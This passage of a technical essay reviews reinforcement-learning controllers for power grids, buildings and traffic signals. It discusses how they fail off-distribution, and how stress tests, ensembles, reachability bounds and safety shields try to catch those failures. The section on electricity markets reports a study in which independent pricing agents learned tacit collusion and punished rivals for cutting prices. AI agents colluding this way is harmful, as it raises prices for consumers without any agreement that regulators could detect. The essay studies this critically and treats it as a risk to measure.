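R_survive adds a small constant for every step survived. R_overload adds up the spare capacity on the lines and turns negative for overloads and lost lines. R_cost subtracts the cost of redispatch and of energy lost as heat. The designers choose the weights α, β and η.

Marchesini and colleagues tested standard RL algorithms with and without two hand-written rules that imitate control-room practice. Under the idle rule, the agent may not act while every line is below 95% of its limit. The recovery rule uses those periods to return the substations to their original wiring, one per step. The table shows the average share of the month survived with proximal policy optimization (PPO), one of the most widely used algorithms. The topology results are for the easiest level.

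| Grid | Topology, PPO alone | With idle rule | With recovery rule | Redispatch, PPO alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations, maintenance | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.17 |
| 36 substations, maintenance and opponent | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| 118 substations, maintenance | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 118 substations, maintenance, opponent and batteries | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.25 |

A survival rate of 0.28 is about eight days out of 28. The agents on the larger grids did this badly even with a list of actions that the designers had already screened for them. Computing time may explain part of it, since each run had a 48-hour limit and the versions with rules completed fewer training steps. The algorithms were also standard ones, without the tailoring that a competition team would add. Building safety limits into the training did not help on the 14-substation grid either, where an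 agent explicitly penalized for overloads performed poorly and overloaded the lines more severely than agents without the penalties.

An accurate simulation of such a controller needs its rules as well as its network. On the 14-substation grid, an older algorithm, DQN, survived 7% of the month by itself and 86% with the idle rule. A modeller who copied the network but left out the rule, which is one line of ordinary code, would be simulating a much worse controller than the one in use.

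### Several agents on one grid

Real grids have several operators, each responsible for a region. *MARL2GRID-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) divides the same simulated grids among several agents that share one reward. For topology tasks, the 118-substation grid has eleven zones, each with strong internal connections and weak links to its neighbours. The number of available actions varies widely between zones, from 52 for one agent to 65,706 for another. Depending on the setting, an agent can observe the whole grid or only its own zone and the lines that cross its border.

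Dividing the work among several agents improved survival on the small grid. Over two years of test data with topology actions, a team of agents trained with MAPPO, the multi-agent version of PPO, survived 79% of the time. A single PPO agent that observed everything survived 38% of the time, and a controller that never acted survived 18%. RL2Grid reports 74% for PPO on a grid of the same size, but that figure is averaged during training and uses a shorter list of actions, so the two results can't be compared directly.

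The idle rule, which greatly helped the single agents, cut the survival of the MAPPO team to about 0.2. Marchesini and colleagues think the rule leaves the team too few chances to practise moves that need two zones to act together. If they are right, a modeller can't assume that a rule that makes one controller safer will also make a group of controllers safer.

The team of MAPPO agents failed at topology control on the grid with 118 substations. Useful switching sequences are rare among so many combinations, and a move that relieves one zone often overloads a line far away. The penalty for that overload arrives late and is shared by all agents, so an agent can't easily tell that it caused the overload. Early random moves can also damage the grid beyond recovery.

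Results were better for redispatch. Over two years of tests on the 118-substation grid, the grid survived 0.29 of the time with no action, 0.34 with automatic line reconnection, 0.58 with the MAPPO team and 0.67 with a single PPO agent. The single agent needed about 10 million training steps, compared with 3 million for the team. Episodes on this grid last a week instead of a month, so these figures are not comparable with the table above.

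The redispatch reward equals 1 minus the average loading of the connected lines, so it can be higher for a grid with an overloaded line than for one without. Three lines at 40%, 60% and 110% of their limits average 70% and give a reward of 0.30. Three lines at 80% each give only 0.20, although the first grid is about to lose a line and the second is not. An agent can still learn to avoid overloads because it loses later rewards if the grid collapses, but it has to experience collapses to learn this.

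### Agents that try to stop a cascade

Other researchers train agents for the minutes after something has broken. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Multi-Stage Cascading Failure Mitigation* (Meng, Xu and Zhu, 2025) uses standard test grids with 14 and 118 buses (connection points, roughly substations). Each episode has up to three stages. In each stage, a disaster breaks a line, overloaded lines may then trip, and the agent sets the output of every generator as a fraction of its capacity. The agent succeeds if the grid meets the conditions for survival at the end. After 300 training episodes, Meng and colleagues tested the agent on 1,000 more and compared it with three very simple strategies.

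| Strategy | Wins, 14 buses | Wins, 118 buses |
|---|---|---|
| RL agent | 95.5% | 97.8% |
| Random output | 52.0% | 51.7% |
| All generators at maximum | 93.3% | 8.4% |
| All generators at half power | 85.6% | 97.0% |

The agent did far better than random output, but on the larger grid it won only 8 more episodes in 1,000 than a strategy of leaving every generator at half power, which is about the size of the sampling error. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that most of the agent's actions were similar. It may have learned little more than a good fixed setting for each grid, which is useful but doesn't need a neural network. The work builds on *Power Grid Cascading Failure Mitigation by Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, 2021), in which an agent adjusted the line limits inside a conventional optimiser and won about 78% of episodes on a modified 118-bus grid. Zhu reported no results for simple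 strategies, so it is hard to say whether 78% was good.

Zhou, He and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems*, trained an agent that instead deliberately disconnects lines. In real cascades, groups of line failures typically occur 10 to 20 minutes apart, and in each gap the agent may disconnect one line or do nothing. Zhou and colleagues first trained the agent to prefer doing nothing, then let it learn by trial and error. Across 1,000 simulated cascades on the 118-bus grid, it clearly reduced the number of line failures and the number of rounds of failure, but it reduced lost load only slightly.

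This follows from the reward, which subtracts about 1 point for each additional line failure. For load shedding, it subtracts the fraction of the remaining load that the grid drops, so cutting off every customer in one round also subtracts 1 point. If the power-flow calculation fails altogether, the penalty is 100 points. In effect, the agent learned to treat losing one line as about as bad as cutting off every customer, which a utility would probably disagree with.

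These grid studies and Liu and Tian's experiment with a learned predictor all measure whether an agent can do the job. To estimate the risk to a region of installing the agent, a modeller would freeze the trained policy, expose it to many disturbances and record the damage each failure caused. The expected loss is Σ pᵢ·Eᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of failure i and Eᵢ is the energy that customers lose in it.

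Suppose agent A fails in 2% of months and leaves 5,000 MWh of demand unmet each time, while agent B fails in 5% of months and leaves 100 MWh unmet each time. A has the higher survival rate, but its expected unmet demand is 100 MWh a month, compared with 5 MWh for B. RL2Grid currently can't distinguish small failures from large ones, because an episode ends when any demand goes unmet, whether in one village or the whole country.

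The simulator also leaves out much of what turns a bad decision into a blackout. Marchesini and colleagues acknowledge that MARL2GRID-TR does not model fast transients or the detailed behaviour of protection devices and inverters. Its five-minute steps would be too long to show them. The random opponent is also a weaker test than the standard grid operators apply to themselves, which requires the system to withstand the loss of any single component, including the one whose loss would do the most damage.

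### When several agents learn at once

A single agent in a simulator can treat the rest of the world as fixed, at least in its rules. Two agents that learn together can't. If agent 1 takes action a₁ and agent 2 follows policy π₂, the next state is

s′ = f(s, a₁, π₂(o₂), d).

While agent 2 is still learning, its policy π₂ keeps changing, so the same action by agent 1 in the same state leads to different results at different times. Researchers call such an environment non-stationary.

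Suppose two power stations can each supply 50 MW at a cost of $20 per MWh, and a city needs 60 MW. Each station offers its power at $40 or $50. The cheaper one sells first, equal offers split the demand, and each station receives the price it asked for. The hourly profits are:

| | B offers $40 | B offers $50 |
|---|---|---|
| A offers $40 | A $600, B $600 | A $1,000, B $300 |
| A offers $50 | A $300, B $1,000 | A $900, B $900 |

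Early in training, both stations try both prices more or less at random. If A tries $40 while B offers $50, A records a profit of $1,000. Once B learns to offer $40 as well, the same action earns A $600, so the record is out of date. Many algorithms make this worse by storing old experience and training on it repeatedly. RL agents have the same problem with outdated experience when they play the Beer Game, a supply-chain exercise in which one player's orders are the next player's demand.

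Where the two stations end up depends partly on luck, such as whether they happened to try $50 together often enough to learn that it is profitable. In a simulation, this luck comes from the random seed, the number that starts the random number generator. A study with one seed therefore shows only one possible history. Both grid benchmarks use five runs per method, which is reasonable for estimating an average but too few to reliably catch unusual outcomes. If one training run in five ends in high prices, five runs will miss that outcome about a third of the time.

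High prices can last without any agreement between the sellers. Suppose both offer $50, and each has learned that if it undercuts the other, the other will offer $40 from then on. Undercutting earns $1,000 once and $600 in every later hour, while staying at $50 earns $900 every hour. With γ again as the weight on later rewards, staying put is worth more when

900/(1 − γ) ≥ 1,000 + 600γ/(1 − γ),

which works out to γ ≥ 0.25. Any seller that cares even moderately about the next hour will keep its price up. Economists call this tacit collusion. It needs sellers that remember what happened and care about the future, and the traders of 2001 could not do it because they had no means of reacting to a rival's last move.

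*AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, 2026) tested whether learning agents would arrive at this by themselves. It cites an earlier experiment on general pricing by Calvano and colleagues, in which independent algorithms consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. The simulated electricity market has seven buses and four generators of 35 to 42 MW each, with one agent controlling each generator. Each agent knows its own past offers, sales and profits and the price at each location, but not its rivals' offers or the grid's layout. It chooses one number, which sets how steeply its offer rises above its true cost. The four agents trained for 100,000 market rounds in each of 18 versions of the market, which combined three levels of demand, three degrees of difference in costs, and a grid with or without line limits.

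Without line limits, prices were modestly above the competitive level. With limits they were much higher, particularly when demand was high and the generators had similar costs. High prices are weak evidence of collusion, though, because a generator behind a congested line can charge a lot without coordinating with the others. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou therefore picked three suspicious cases and ran three tests on each.

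The first test forced one agent to take the largest immediate profit and recorded how the others responded. If the sellers were tacitly colluding, the others should cut their prices, making the deviation unprofitable, and then return to the old level. The second test retrained the agents with almost no memory or concern for the future, which should remove any ability to punish deviations. The third let the agents take turns maximising their immediate profit, to see whether the first to deviate gained initially but ended up worse off than before.

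In two cases, both with low demand, the results were consistent with tacit collusion on all three tests. The other agents punished the agent that deviated, then stopped, and agents without memory did not punish at all. In the third case no agent punished the deviation, and Seredyński and Tsaousoglou attribute the high prices to the grid alone. Even in the first two cases, agents without memory offered roughly the same high prices, so congestion must have supported a good part of the markup.

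This result should be treated with some caution. The three cases were the most suspicious of the 18, so two out of three is not an estimate of how common collusion would be. Demand and costs stayed fixed during each run, which makes it much easier for agents to settle into a pattern than in a real market. The paper also reports no repeat runs with different seeds. The most serious problem for anyone worried about rival companies is that, during training, the part of each agent that evaluates its actions could use joint information about the market, including what the other agents were doing. Although the finished policies acted on private information, competing firms would not share information in this way during training, and agents trained in isolation might not find the same pattern. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou call their findings an alarm bell and not a conclusion.

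Still, this study measures how competent agents affect everyone else, which the grid benchmarks do not. Separating the causes of high prices also helps regulators. If line limits cause the high prices, a new transmission line would bring them down. If the agents are punishing each other for price cuts, the line would remove only part of the markup, and the regulator would also have to change what the agents can observe or how often they can respond.

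## Behaviour in conditions the controller was not trained on

Agents trained in Grid2Op or a simulated market learn only from the situations their simulator produces, and they will meet others once they control real equipment. A trained network still returns an action in those situations, because it can compute an output from any list of numbers. An optimiser given contradictory limits stops and reports that it found no solution, but a network does this only if somebody adds a check for it. The battery agent that trained on prices between $20 and $150 would return some number of megawatts for a price of $5,000, and nobody knows that number until somebody tries the price. A single price is easy to test, but a real crisis is harder because the simulator may never produce the same combination of inputs.

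Conditions are off-distribution when they are unlike those on which the controller was trained or tested. The next state is again s′ = f(s, a, π₂(o₂), d), and the controller observes o = h(s), where h stands for the sensors. A controller can end up off-distribution in three ways:

- **Rare states.** The equations are the same as in training, but the state or the disturbance hardly ever occurred there. A heatwave is an example, and so is the loss of four power lines at once.
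- **Changed physics or faulty sensors.** The same action now has a different effect (f has changed), or the same state now produces a different reading (h has changed), as with the battery's frozen meter.
- **Changed behaviour by other agents.** The policy π₂ is different, for example because drivers avoid a blocked road.

More runs of the same simulator can only help with rare states. For the others, the modeller has to change the simulator.

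### An office building and five road networks

*Physics-informed Modularized Neural Network for Advanced Building Control by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a three-month trial in which an RL agent ran the heating and cooling of a small office building. The agent had trained inside a neural network that predicted room temperature from the weather, the occupants and the heating or cooling supplied. Compared with standard control logic, it cut the overall load on the heating and cooling coils by about 31% and reduced temperature deviations outside the comfort range from 1.04 to 0.07 degree-hours a day.

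The agent performed badly on some days. The occupants had moved out in January, and the researchers replaced their body heat with heat lamps, which changed the room's physics. The lamps gave off less heat than the prediction model assumed, so the model overestimated the room temperature, and on 11 February the agent kept cooling a room that did not need it. On 7 March the researchers replaced the model and the agent with versions trained on data collected since the lamps went in, which for the agent meant about a month of winter weather. On 11 March, a much warmer day than any in that month, the room temperature rose above its upper limit and the agent shut off the cooling.

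The fix for the changed physics had made this state rare in the training data, because the researchers had discarded the warm days along with the outdated heat data. They then retrained the agent on all their historical data, using the corrected model, and the room stayed close to its temperature limit on the later days they plotted. The evidence for each failure is a single example day in one building, but the building was real, and anyone in the room would have noticed that it was too hot and the cooling was off.

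*Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (2025) includes drivers' reactions to blocked lanes. Its simulator, T-REX, blocks random lanes for a random time. Drivers learn about the blockage from the radio, road signs or apps, or see it themselves, and some of them choose another route. Earlier studies of learned traffic signals in accidents mostly left out this rerouting, so the signals had to handle the blocked street but not the traffic diverted onto other streets.

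The researchers trained controllers on ordinary traffic and tested them, without further training, on traffic with accidents. They used one artificial grid of streets and four networks from Cologne and Ingolstadt. They measured degradation as (I′ − I)/I, where I is the result in the training conditions and I′ is the result in the test. For IDQN, a method in which each junction learns independently, degradation was 0.61 on the artificial grid, 1.54 on a seven-junction corridor in Ingolstadt and 0.11 on a 21-junction region of the same city. Accidents slow traffic under any controller. In a companion experiment on the artificial grid, average travel time rose from 145 to 161 seconds, about 11%, under a simple rule that gives green to the movement with the most approaching vehicles.

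In many cases, controllers trained on ordinary traffic handled accidents better than controllers trained on accidents did. The proposed explanation is that the accident-trained controllers overfitted to the particular accidents in their training. Short training may also have contributed, since IDQN trained on only about 200 accidents, two in each of 100 episodes.

### "Just run the real controller"

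A modeller who has the trained network may see no need to guess about any of this. Put the network in the simulator, create the crisis and watch what it does. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The simulation runs the controller that is in the field, with the same settings and surrounding code.
2. In a simulated crisis, the controller receives the observations it would receive in a real one.
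3. The simulated system responds to the controller's actions as the real one would.
4. The simulated crises include the ones that will happen.

The argument is valid, so if all four premises are true, the simulation shows what the controller will do in a crisis.

Running the right controller is the easiest premise to satisfy, at least for someone with access to the software, but the simulated controller has to be updated when the real one changes. The office building had three different agents between mid-February and mid-March, so a simulation built in February with the first agent would have been out of date three weeks later.

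Most simulators copy the true state into the controller's inputs, so by default the controller usually sees no measurement errors. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, add such errors to Grid2Op. At each step, with some probability, their program picks one measurement of generation, demand or line flow. One time in five it replaces the value with zero, as if the meter had failed, and otherwise it multiplies the value by a random factor. The fault lasts six steps on average, or half an hour, and changes only the controller's inputs, not the grid itself. This is a clear improvement on perfect sensors, but the faults start one at a time and at random, whereas a substation fire could disable every meter in the building at once.

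The office experiment also shows how the premise about the system's response can fail without anyone noticing. The researchers compared two learned models of the building. A standard neural network predicted room temperature with an average error of 0.38°C, slightly better than the 0.41°C of a network with physical constraints built in. But when they varied the heating and cooling supplied from 4 kW to −4 kW, the standard network's prediction hardly changed. It had learned the building's usual temperature pattern but not the effect of the equipment, so an agent training inside it could have learned that cooling makes no difference. More training data made this worse. A simulator can therefore pass an accuracy test on ordinary days and still be useless for studying control.

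Grid simulators are built on physical equations and don't have this weakness, but the survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the gap between Grid2Op's test cases and real grids as a significant challenge. Liu and Tian's controller did well on held-out episodes from the same simulated grid, but they say that the results do not establish robustness to measurement errors, communication delays, different protection settings or off-distribution conditions.

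The best evidence on the premise about coverage comes from a traffic experiment. Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, trained two controllers for one simulated junction, the first only on traffic pattern A and the second on patterns A, B and C. They compared both with actuated control, the common system that lengthens or ends a green light when detectors register vehicles. On pattern A, both controllers cut average delay by 11% to 32%, depending on the direction of travel. Kwesiga and colleagues then tried three new patterns and measured how much each differed from the others on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1.

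| New pattern | Distance from A | Distance from the nearest of A, B and C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.216 | 0.205 | Both controllers beat actuated control in most directions |
| F | 0.455 | 0.347 | The three-pattern controller clearly did better on most busy movements |
| D | 0.603 | 0.349 | The one-pattern controller did worse than actuated control for eastbound traffic |

On pattern D, the three-pattern controller still beat actuated control in most directions, except for two left turns that only 60 vehicles an hour used. This was a demanding test because Kwesiga and colleagues had re-timed the actuated signals for each new pattern, which nobody would have time to do in an emergency. Varied training helped, but performance took about 1,250 episodes to settle, compared with 500 for the single pattern.

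However, the three-pattern controller was never tested on a pattern more than 0.35 from one it had trained on (third column of the table), so its performance at 0.6 is unknown. Every pattern also kept demand between half the junction's capacity and 5% above it, a range that would not include an evacuation.

Running the real controller is still the best method for any condition that the simulator can reproduce faithfully. Engineers then have to assess the simulator rather than the neural network, which is easier because they understand power flows and traffic better than they understand network weights.

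### What a clean test record proves

The formula for how many runs it takes to catch a rare error can also be solved for the failure rate. If a controller completes 3,000 independent simulated runs without a failure, the formula gives 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below 0.1%. For n runs without a failure, the 95% upper limit is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

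In Liu and Tian's tests, the grid would have survived 42 episodes with no intervention, and their controller did not cause a failure in any of them. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate in such episodes is about 3/42, or 7%. A controller that caused a failure in one such episode in 15, on average, would still cause none in 42 episodes about one time in 18.

The rule says nothing about situations unlike those in the test. If q is the share of real situations that are off-distribution, the total failure rate is

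R = (1 − q)·p_in + q·p_out,

where p_in is the failure rate in familiar conditions and p_out is the rate in unfamiliar ones. Suppose q is 1%. The 3,000 clean runs put p_in between 0 and 0.1%, but p_out could be anything from 0 to 100%. At worst, R = 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 100%, or about 1.1%. At best it is 0. The test record covers 99% of situations, yet the other 1% accounts for about ten-elevenths of the worst case.

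Some ways of reducing this worst case work much better than others:

| Evidence or change | Highest possible total failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3,000 clean runs, 1% of situations off-distribution | 1.10% |
| 30,000 clean runs instead | 1.01% |
| 3,000 clean runs, and wider training halves the off-distribution share | 0.60% |
| 3,000 clean runs, plus 59 clean runs in off-distribution situations | 0.15% |

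In the last row, 59 clean runs limit p_out to about 5%. (Each limit holds with 95% confidence, so both hold together with a little over 90%.) Those 59 runs lower the worst case far more than 27,000 extra runs in familiar conditions would. But the limit is valid only if the runs are a random sample of the unfamiliar situations that will occur, and no one can draw such a sample. The 1% share of unfamiliar situations is also a guess. If the true share is 5%, the worst case without a limit on p_out is 5.1%.

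Researchers either look for failures in conditions that ordinary test runs seldom reach or try to detect and contain unfamiliar conditions when they arise.

### Looking for failures on purpose

The simplest method is to hold some failures out of training and test the controller on them afterwards. *Federated Physics-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Distributed Stability Control in Smart Grids* (2026) did this with controllers that steady generators after a short circuit. On three held-out faults, the learned controllers restored stability in 7 to 12 seconds, about as fast as on some of the faults they had trained on. A conventional controller with complete information about the grid took 43 seconds on average. That is a good result, but the held-out faults were the same kind as those in training, short circuits that tripped a line, only in new places.

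Holding out a whole climate from training is a tougher test. *ADAPT* (2026) moves learned building controllers between summer and winter and between Stockholm and Arizona, and reports that its method holds up substantially better than the alternatives. *Building2Building* (2026) provides 6,000 simulated buildings of different types, climates and equipment for such experiments. Using another region's weather is an easy way to simulate a plausible heatwave, because an Arizona summer is real weather but outside the training data of a controller trained in Stockholm.

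On a small grid, a modeller can test every combination of a few line outages. Peter and Korkali (2024), in *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents*, disconnected every possible set of one to five lines on a 20-line grid, 21,699 sets in all. They also raised demand by 25% and added an opponent that kept cutting heavily loaded lines. Averaged over all sets of five lines, survival was 99.11 with the agent and 0.93 without it.

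Oddly, the agent's lowest average, 95.10, was for the loss of a single line. There are only 20 such cases, so if 100 means full survival, one immediate blackout would lower the average by five points. An operator would want to know whether there is such a line, but can't learn this from an average. Testing every combination of lost lines also quickly becomes impractical, since a grid with 59 lines has about 5 million sets of five.

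Adversarial search replaces the full list with a hunt for the worst case. Tjhay and colleagues do this with sensor errors. Let L(s) be the value that the network gives to its preferred action when the observation is s. For each input i, they nudge the reading up and down and record how much L changes:

gᵢ = [L(s + 0.01eᵢ) − L(s − 0.01eᵢ)] / 0.02,

where eᵢ changes input i and leaves the rest alone. They then shift all the readings slightly in the direction that makes the preferred action look worse, and repeat, never moving any reading by more than 10%. They chose that limit because earlier work had found that a grid's own data checks can miss errors of that size. The method does not require access to the network's weights, but it needs two runs of the network per input. An observation with 765 numbers, the size in one 36-substation test grid, takes 1,530 runs for a single round.

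A worst-case search does not estimate how likely the worst case is. A scenario in which hundreds of meters all err by 10%, each in the most harmful direction, is a much better model of a skilled attack than of worn-out equipment.

Developers can also use such attacks in training. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) proposes this for a controller that keeps grid voltage within limits, arguing that ordinary RL controllers are highly vulnerable to measurement errors and extreme conditions. *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (2025) found that agents trained against an opponent earned lower rewards but varied less between runs.

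An agent trained against an opponent may learn to beat only that opponent. *A cascading policy learning framework for enhancing power grid resilience* makes this criticism of earlier work on adversarial training. It tests its own agent in 100 scenarios at a higher difficulty than in training, with an opponent that cuts lines for four hours and then waits a day. Surviving for 24 hours counts as a success, so the agent may succeed after facing only one attack. With 100 scenarios, even a perfect score would only put an upper limit of about 3% on the failure rate.

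Adaptive stress testing looks for the likeliest failure instead of the worst. Engineers developed it for software that prevents aircraft collisions. A second RL agent, the tester, chooses the disturbances d₁, d₂ and so on, and its aim is to maximise

Σ log p(dₜ), on condition that the run ends in failure,

where p(dₜ) is the probability of each disturbance. Suppose a grid goes down if three meters fail together, each with a probability of 1%, or if one particular line trips, which has a probability of 1 in 10,000. If the events are independent, the meters' combined probability is one in a million, so the tester should settle on the line. This gives engineers a ranked list of things to fix, which a worst-case search does not. But somebody has to supply the probabilities, and for rare events they are mostly guesses. If the tester finds no failure, there may be none, or the search may have stopped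 too early. The tester also can't choose a disturbance that the simulator doesn't contain, so it would never have replaced the office's occupants with heat lamps.

### Ensembles and reachability bounds

Ensemble disagreement can reveal unfamiliar conditions while the controller is running. The developers train several networks on the same data from different random starting points. The networks' outputs should be similar in familiar conditions but may diverge in unfamiliar ones, where the training data did not constrain them. Suppose five battery agents were trained on a price range that includes $100 but not $500. At $100 they choose 60, 62, 58, 61 and 59 MW, with a standard deviation of 1.4 MW. At $500 they choose 60, 90, 35, 100 and 75 MW, with a standard deviation of 23 MW. If the controller calls for help whenever the standard deviation exceeds 10 MW, it would proceed at $100 and call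 for help at $500.

The method fails when bad inputs look normal. If the price is $100 and the meter has stuck at 100 MWh, both inputs look ordinary to all five agents, so they agree to within a megawatt or two and drain the battery. Networks trained on the same data can also make the same mistake. In early March the office agents had trained on only one cool month, so five of them might well have agreed to switch off the cooling.

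Reachability analysis calculates, without test runs, a range that must contain every state the system could reach from a given range of starting states. For example, a battery controller might be a neural network with a single unit, a = max(0, 2Ê − 40), where Ê is the reported energy in MWh and a is the output in MW. If the battery holds between 50 and 60 MWh and the reading may be off by up to 5 MWh, the reading is between 45 and 65 MWh and the output is between 50 and 90 MW. In 15 minutes the battery delivers between 12.5 and 22.5 MWh, which leaves it with between 27.5 and 47.5 MWh. This range holds for every sensor error within the limit, a far stronger guarantee than any number of test runs without a failure could support.

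This method becomes more overcautious with each step. The calculation above combined the lowest energy with the highest output, but a battery with little energy also has a low reading and delivers less. The true range is 32.5 to 42.5 MWh. After another 15 minutes, the same method gives a lower limit of 11.25 MWh, while the true minimum is 23.75 MWh. The battery's reserve is 20 MWh, so the analysis raises a false alarm after only two steps. An RL2Grid episode has about 8,000 steps and involves a neural network with many thousands of parameters. Better algorithms keep track of the link between energy and output and get much tighter ranges, but the computation they need grows with the size of the neural network and the length of the period.

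A guarantee of this kind also holds only if its assumptions do. The frozen meter was eventually wrong by 100 MWh, not 5. If the analyst allows for errors that large, the reachable range grows to include nearly everything the equipment can do, and the result is close to an envelope model.

### The layer that takes over

Well-designed systems don't give a network the last word. A separate piece of code checks each action or observation, and if the check fails, a simpler controller takes over:

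a = π(o) if the check passes, otherwise π_safe(o).

A simulation that leaves this layer out can overstate the risk. On 11 March, a check for "room above its limit and cooling off" would have returned the office to its standard control logic within minutes. Suppose the check detects 80% of off-distribution situations and the fallback fails in 5% of those. In the risk formula, the off-distribution 1% then contributes at most 0.01 × (0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 100%), or 0.24%, and the highest possible total falls from 1.1% to about 0.34%. Most of the remaining risk comes from situations the check misses.

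*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) tests a safety layer, or "shield", that can veto a learned controller's actions. The controller was trained on a 14-substation grid and then run without retraining on grids it had never seen. The shield intervened about once every ten episodes on one of these grids and ten times per episode on a much larger one. A modeller who relied on the first rate would underestimate how much the shield matters on the larger grid.

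It is less clear whether the shield prevented any blackouts. On the large grid, every version survived all 200 steps, including the plain agent without the shield, so the test was too easy to show how much the shield would help in an emergency. The shield by itself made 18.8 vetoes per episode, and the most heavily loaded line averaged 91% of its limit, compared with 88% for the plain agent. Combining the shield with a controller that splits its decisions into two levels gave the lowest loading, 87%.

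The fallback needs to be tested as carefully as the network. It often reads the same sensors, so a frozen meter can mislead both. By the time a check detects a problem and the fallback takes over, the network may have emptied the battery or left the grid's lines close to their limits. A fallback that works from a normal starting point may fail from there, so a modeller should start it from the states in which the network fails. If the fallback is a request to a person, the number of requests people can handle also matters, as it did for Waymo's robotaxis at San Francisco's dark traffic signals.

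## Many controllers responding to one signal

A data centre's backup power supply is a fallback layer, like the simple controller that takes over from a neural network. When the grid voltage leaves its normal range, fixed logic in the device switches the computers to batteries so they keep running. For a single building, this is nearly always the right decision. When dozens of buildings switch in the same second, the grid has far more generation than demand, and its frequency and voltage rise.

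In a correlated response to a shared signal, many controllers observe the same input and act alike without reacting to one another, unlike in a cascade, where early failures change the conditions for later ones. For the grid, this is a common-mode failure, even though every device did what its owner wanted.

A correlated response and a cascade look much the same in an event log, but a simulation can separate them with two runs. The first run is closed-loop, so each disconnection changes the voltage at the other sites. In the second, every site receives the voltage from a run in which no site disconnected. Disconnections that happen in both runs are a correlated response, and those that happen only in the first are a cascade.

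Fast voltage control after the first disconnections can stop a cascade, but a correlated response finishes before the control can act.

### How settings add up

Engineers express voltage in per unit (pu), a fraction of its normal value, so 0.7 pu is 70%. Suppose site i disconnects when the voltage v falls below its setting θᵢ. The share of sites that disconnect is

S(v) = share of sites with θᵢ > v = 1 − F(v),

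where F is the cumulative distribution of the settings. A graph of lost load against voltage is therefore the same distribution, counted down from the highest setting.

Two hypothetical fleets each have 100 sites of 30 MW. The settings in one are spread evenly from 0.5 to 0.9 pu, while every site in the other uses 0.7 pu, so the average setting is the same.

| Lowest voltage | Load lost, spread settings | Load lost, identical settings |
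|---|---|---|
| 0.85 pu | 375 MW | 0 MW |
| 0.71 pu | 1,425 MW | 0 MW |
| 0.69 pu | 1,575 MW | 3,000 MW |
| 0.55 pu | 2,625 MW | 3,000 MW |
| 0.40 pu | 3,000 MW | 3,000 MW |

When all controllers have the same setting, the fleet's response jumps at a single voltage instead of increasing gradually as dips get deeper. An operator who had watched the second fleet through many dips to 0.75 pu would have no warning of what happens at 0.69 pu. The last row shows that once a dip is deeper than every setting, varying the settings makes no difference.

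Real devices also have timers, so a site disconnects only if the voltage stays below θᵢ for longer than a time τᵢ, and the modeller needs the joint distribution of both. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026), a preprint that reviews 160 documents, describes a Virginia site that shed about 20% of its load when one phase fell to 0.72 pu for 67 milliseconds. The same site later shed all its load during a milder sag to 0.75 pu that lasted 75 milliseconds. A 70-millisecond timer on most of the equipment would explain the difference, but so would a change of settings between the events.

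Nobody has published the distribution of settings for a whole region. According to a slide from ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, in a CIGRE US National Committee webinar (2025), similar dips cause very different percentages of load reduction at different sites, which suggests that settings vary widely. Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services who designs such systems, argues the opposite for data centres in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*. He thinks companies copied reference designs from campus to campus, and "correlated design produced correlated tripping". His article is an opinion piece without data on settings. Both accounts could be true if settings vary between companies but hardly at all within one. The ERCOT events also mostly involved cryptocurrency mines, which have different protection from data centres.

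### Three dips in a minute: 10 July 2024

At about 7 pm on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester, which protects equipment from voltage surges, failed on a 230 kV line in northern Virginia and caused a permanent short circuit. Relays disconnect a faulted line within a few hundredths of a second. They then reconnect it to test whether the fault has gone, because many faults are temporary, such as a branch that touches the line and falls away. The relays at each end of this line tried to reconnect it three times, with the first attempt at both ends together and the rest staggered. Counting the original short circuit, the grid was exposed to the fault six times in 82 seconds.

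The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability standards for the high-voltage grid, published its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* in January 2025. The review found that the relays cleared every fault correctly. During the faults, the voltage in the affected area fell to between 0.25 and 0.40 pu.

About 1,500 MW of data-centre demand disappeared from the grid, though the utility's equipment did not disconnect any of it. Bauer (2025) counts about 60 separate loads of 2 to 85 MW each, at 25 to 30 substations, in *Data Center Event*. The grid was never in serious danger, but its frequency rose from the normal 60 Hz to 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage reached 1.07 pu, and operators lowered it by switching off capacitor banks, which raise voltage.

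NERC asked the data centre owners what had happened and found three common behaviours. Many sites have an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) that switches to batteries and returns to the grid soon after the voltage recovers. Others have a rotary UPS, in which a flywheel carries the load until a diesel engine starts, and a person typically has to transfer the load back. The third behaviour, which works with either type of UPS, is to count voltage dips. If there are too many in a short time, the site moves to backup power and stays there until somebody reconnects it.

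For a dip at time t, the scheme is

c(t) = number of dips in the last W seconds, including this one;

transfer if c(t) ≥ n.

NERC gives n = 3 and W = 60 seconds as typical values. Its published timestamps are enough to run the scheme:

| Dip | Cause | Seconds after first dip | Duration | Dips in last 60 s | Dips in last 15 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Initial fault | 0 | 42 ms | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Both ends reclose | 0.53 | 66 ms | 2 | 2 |
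| 3 | End A recloses | 15.86 | 58 ms | 3 | 1 |
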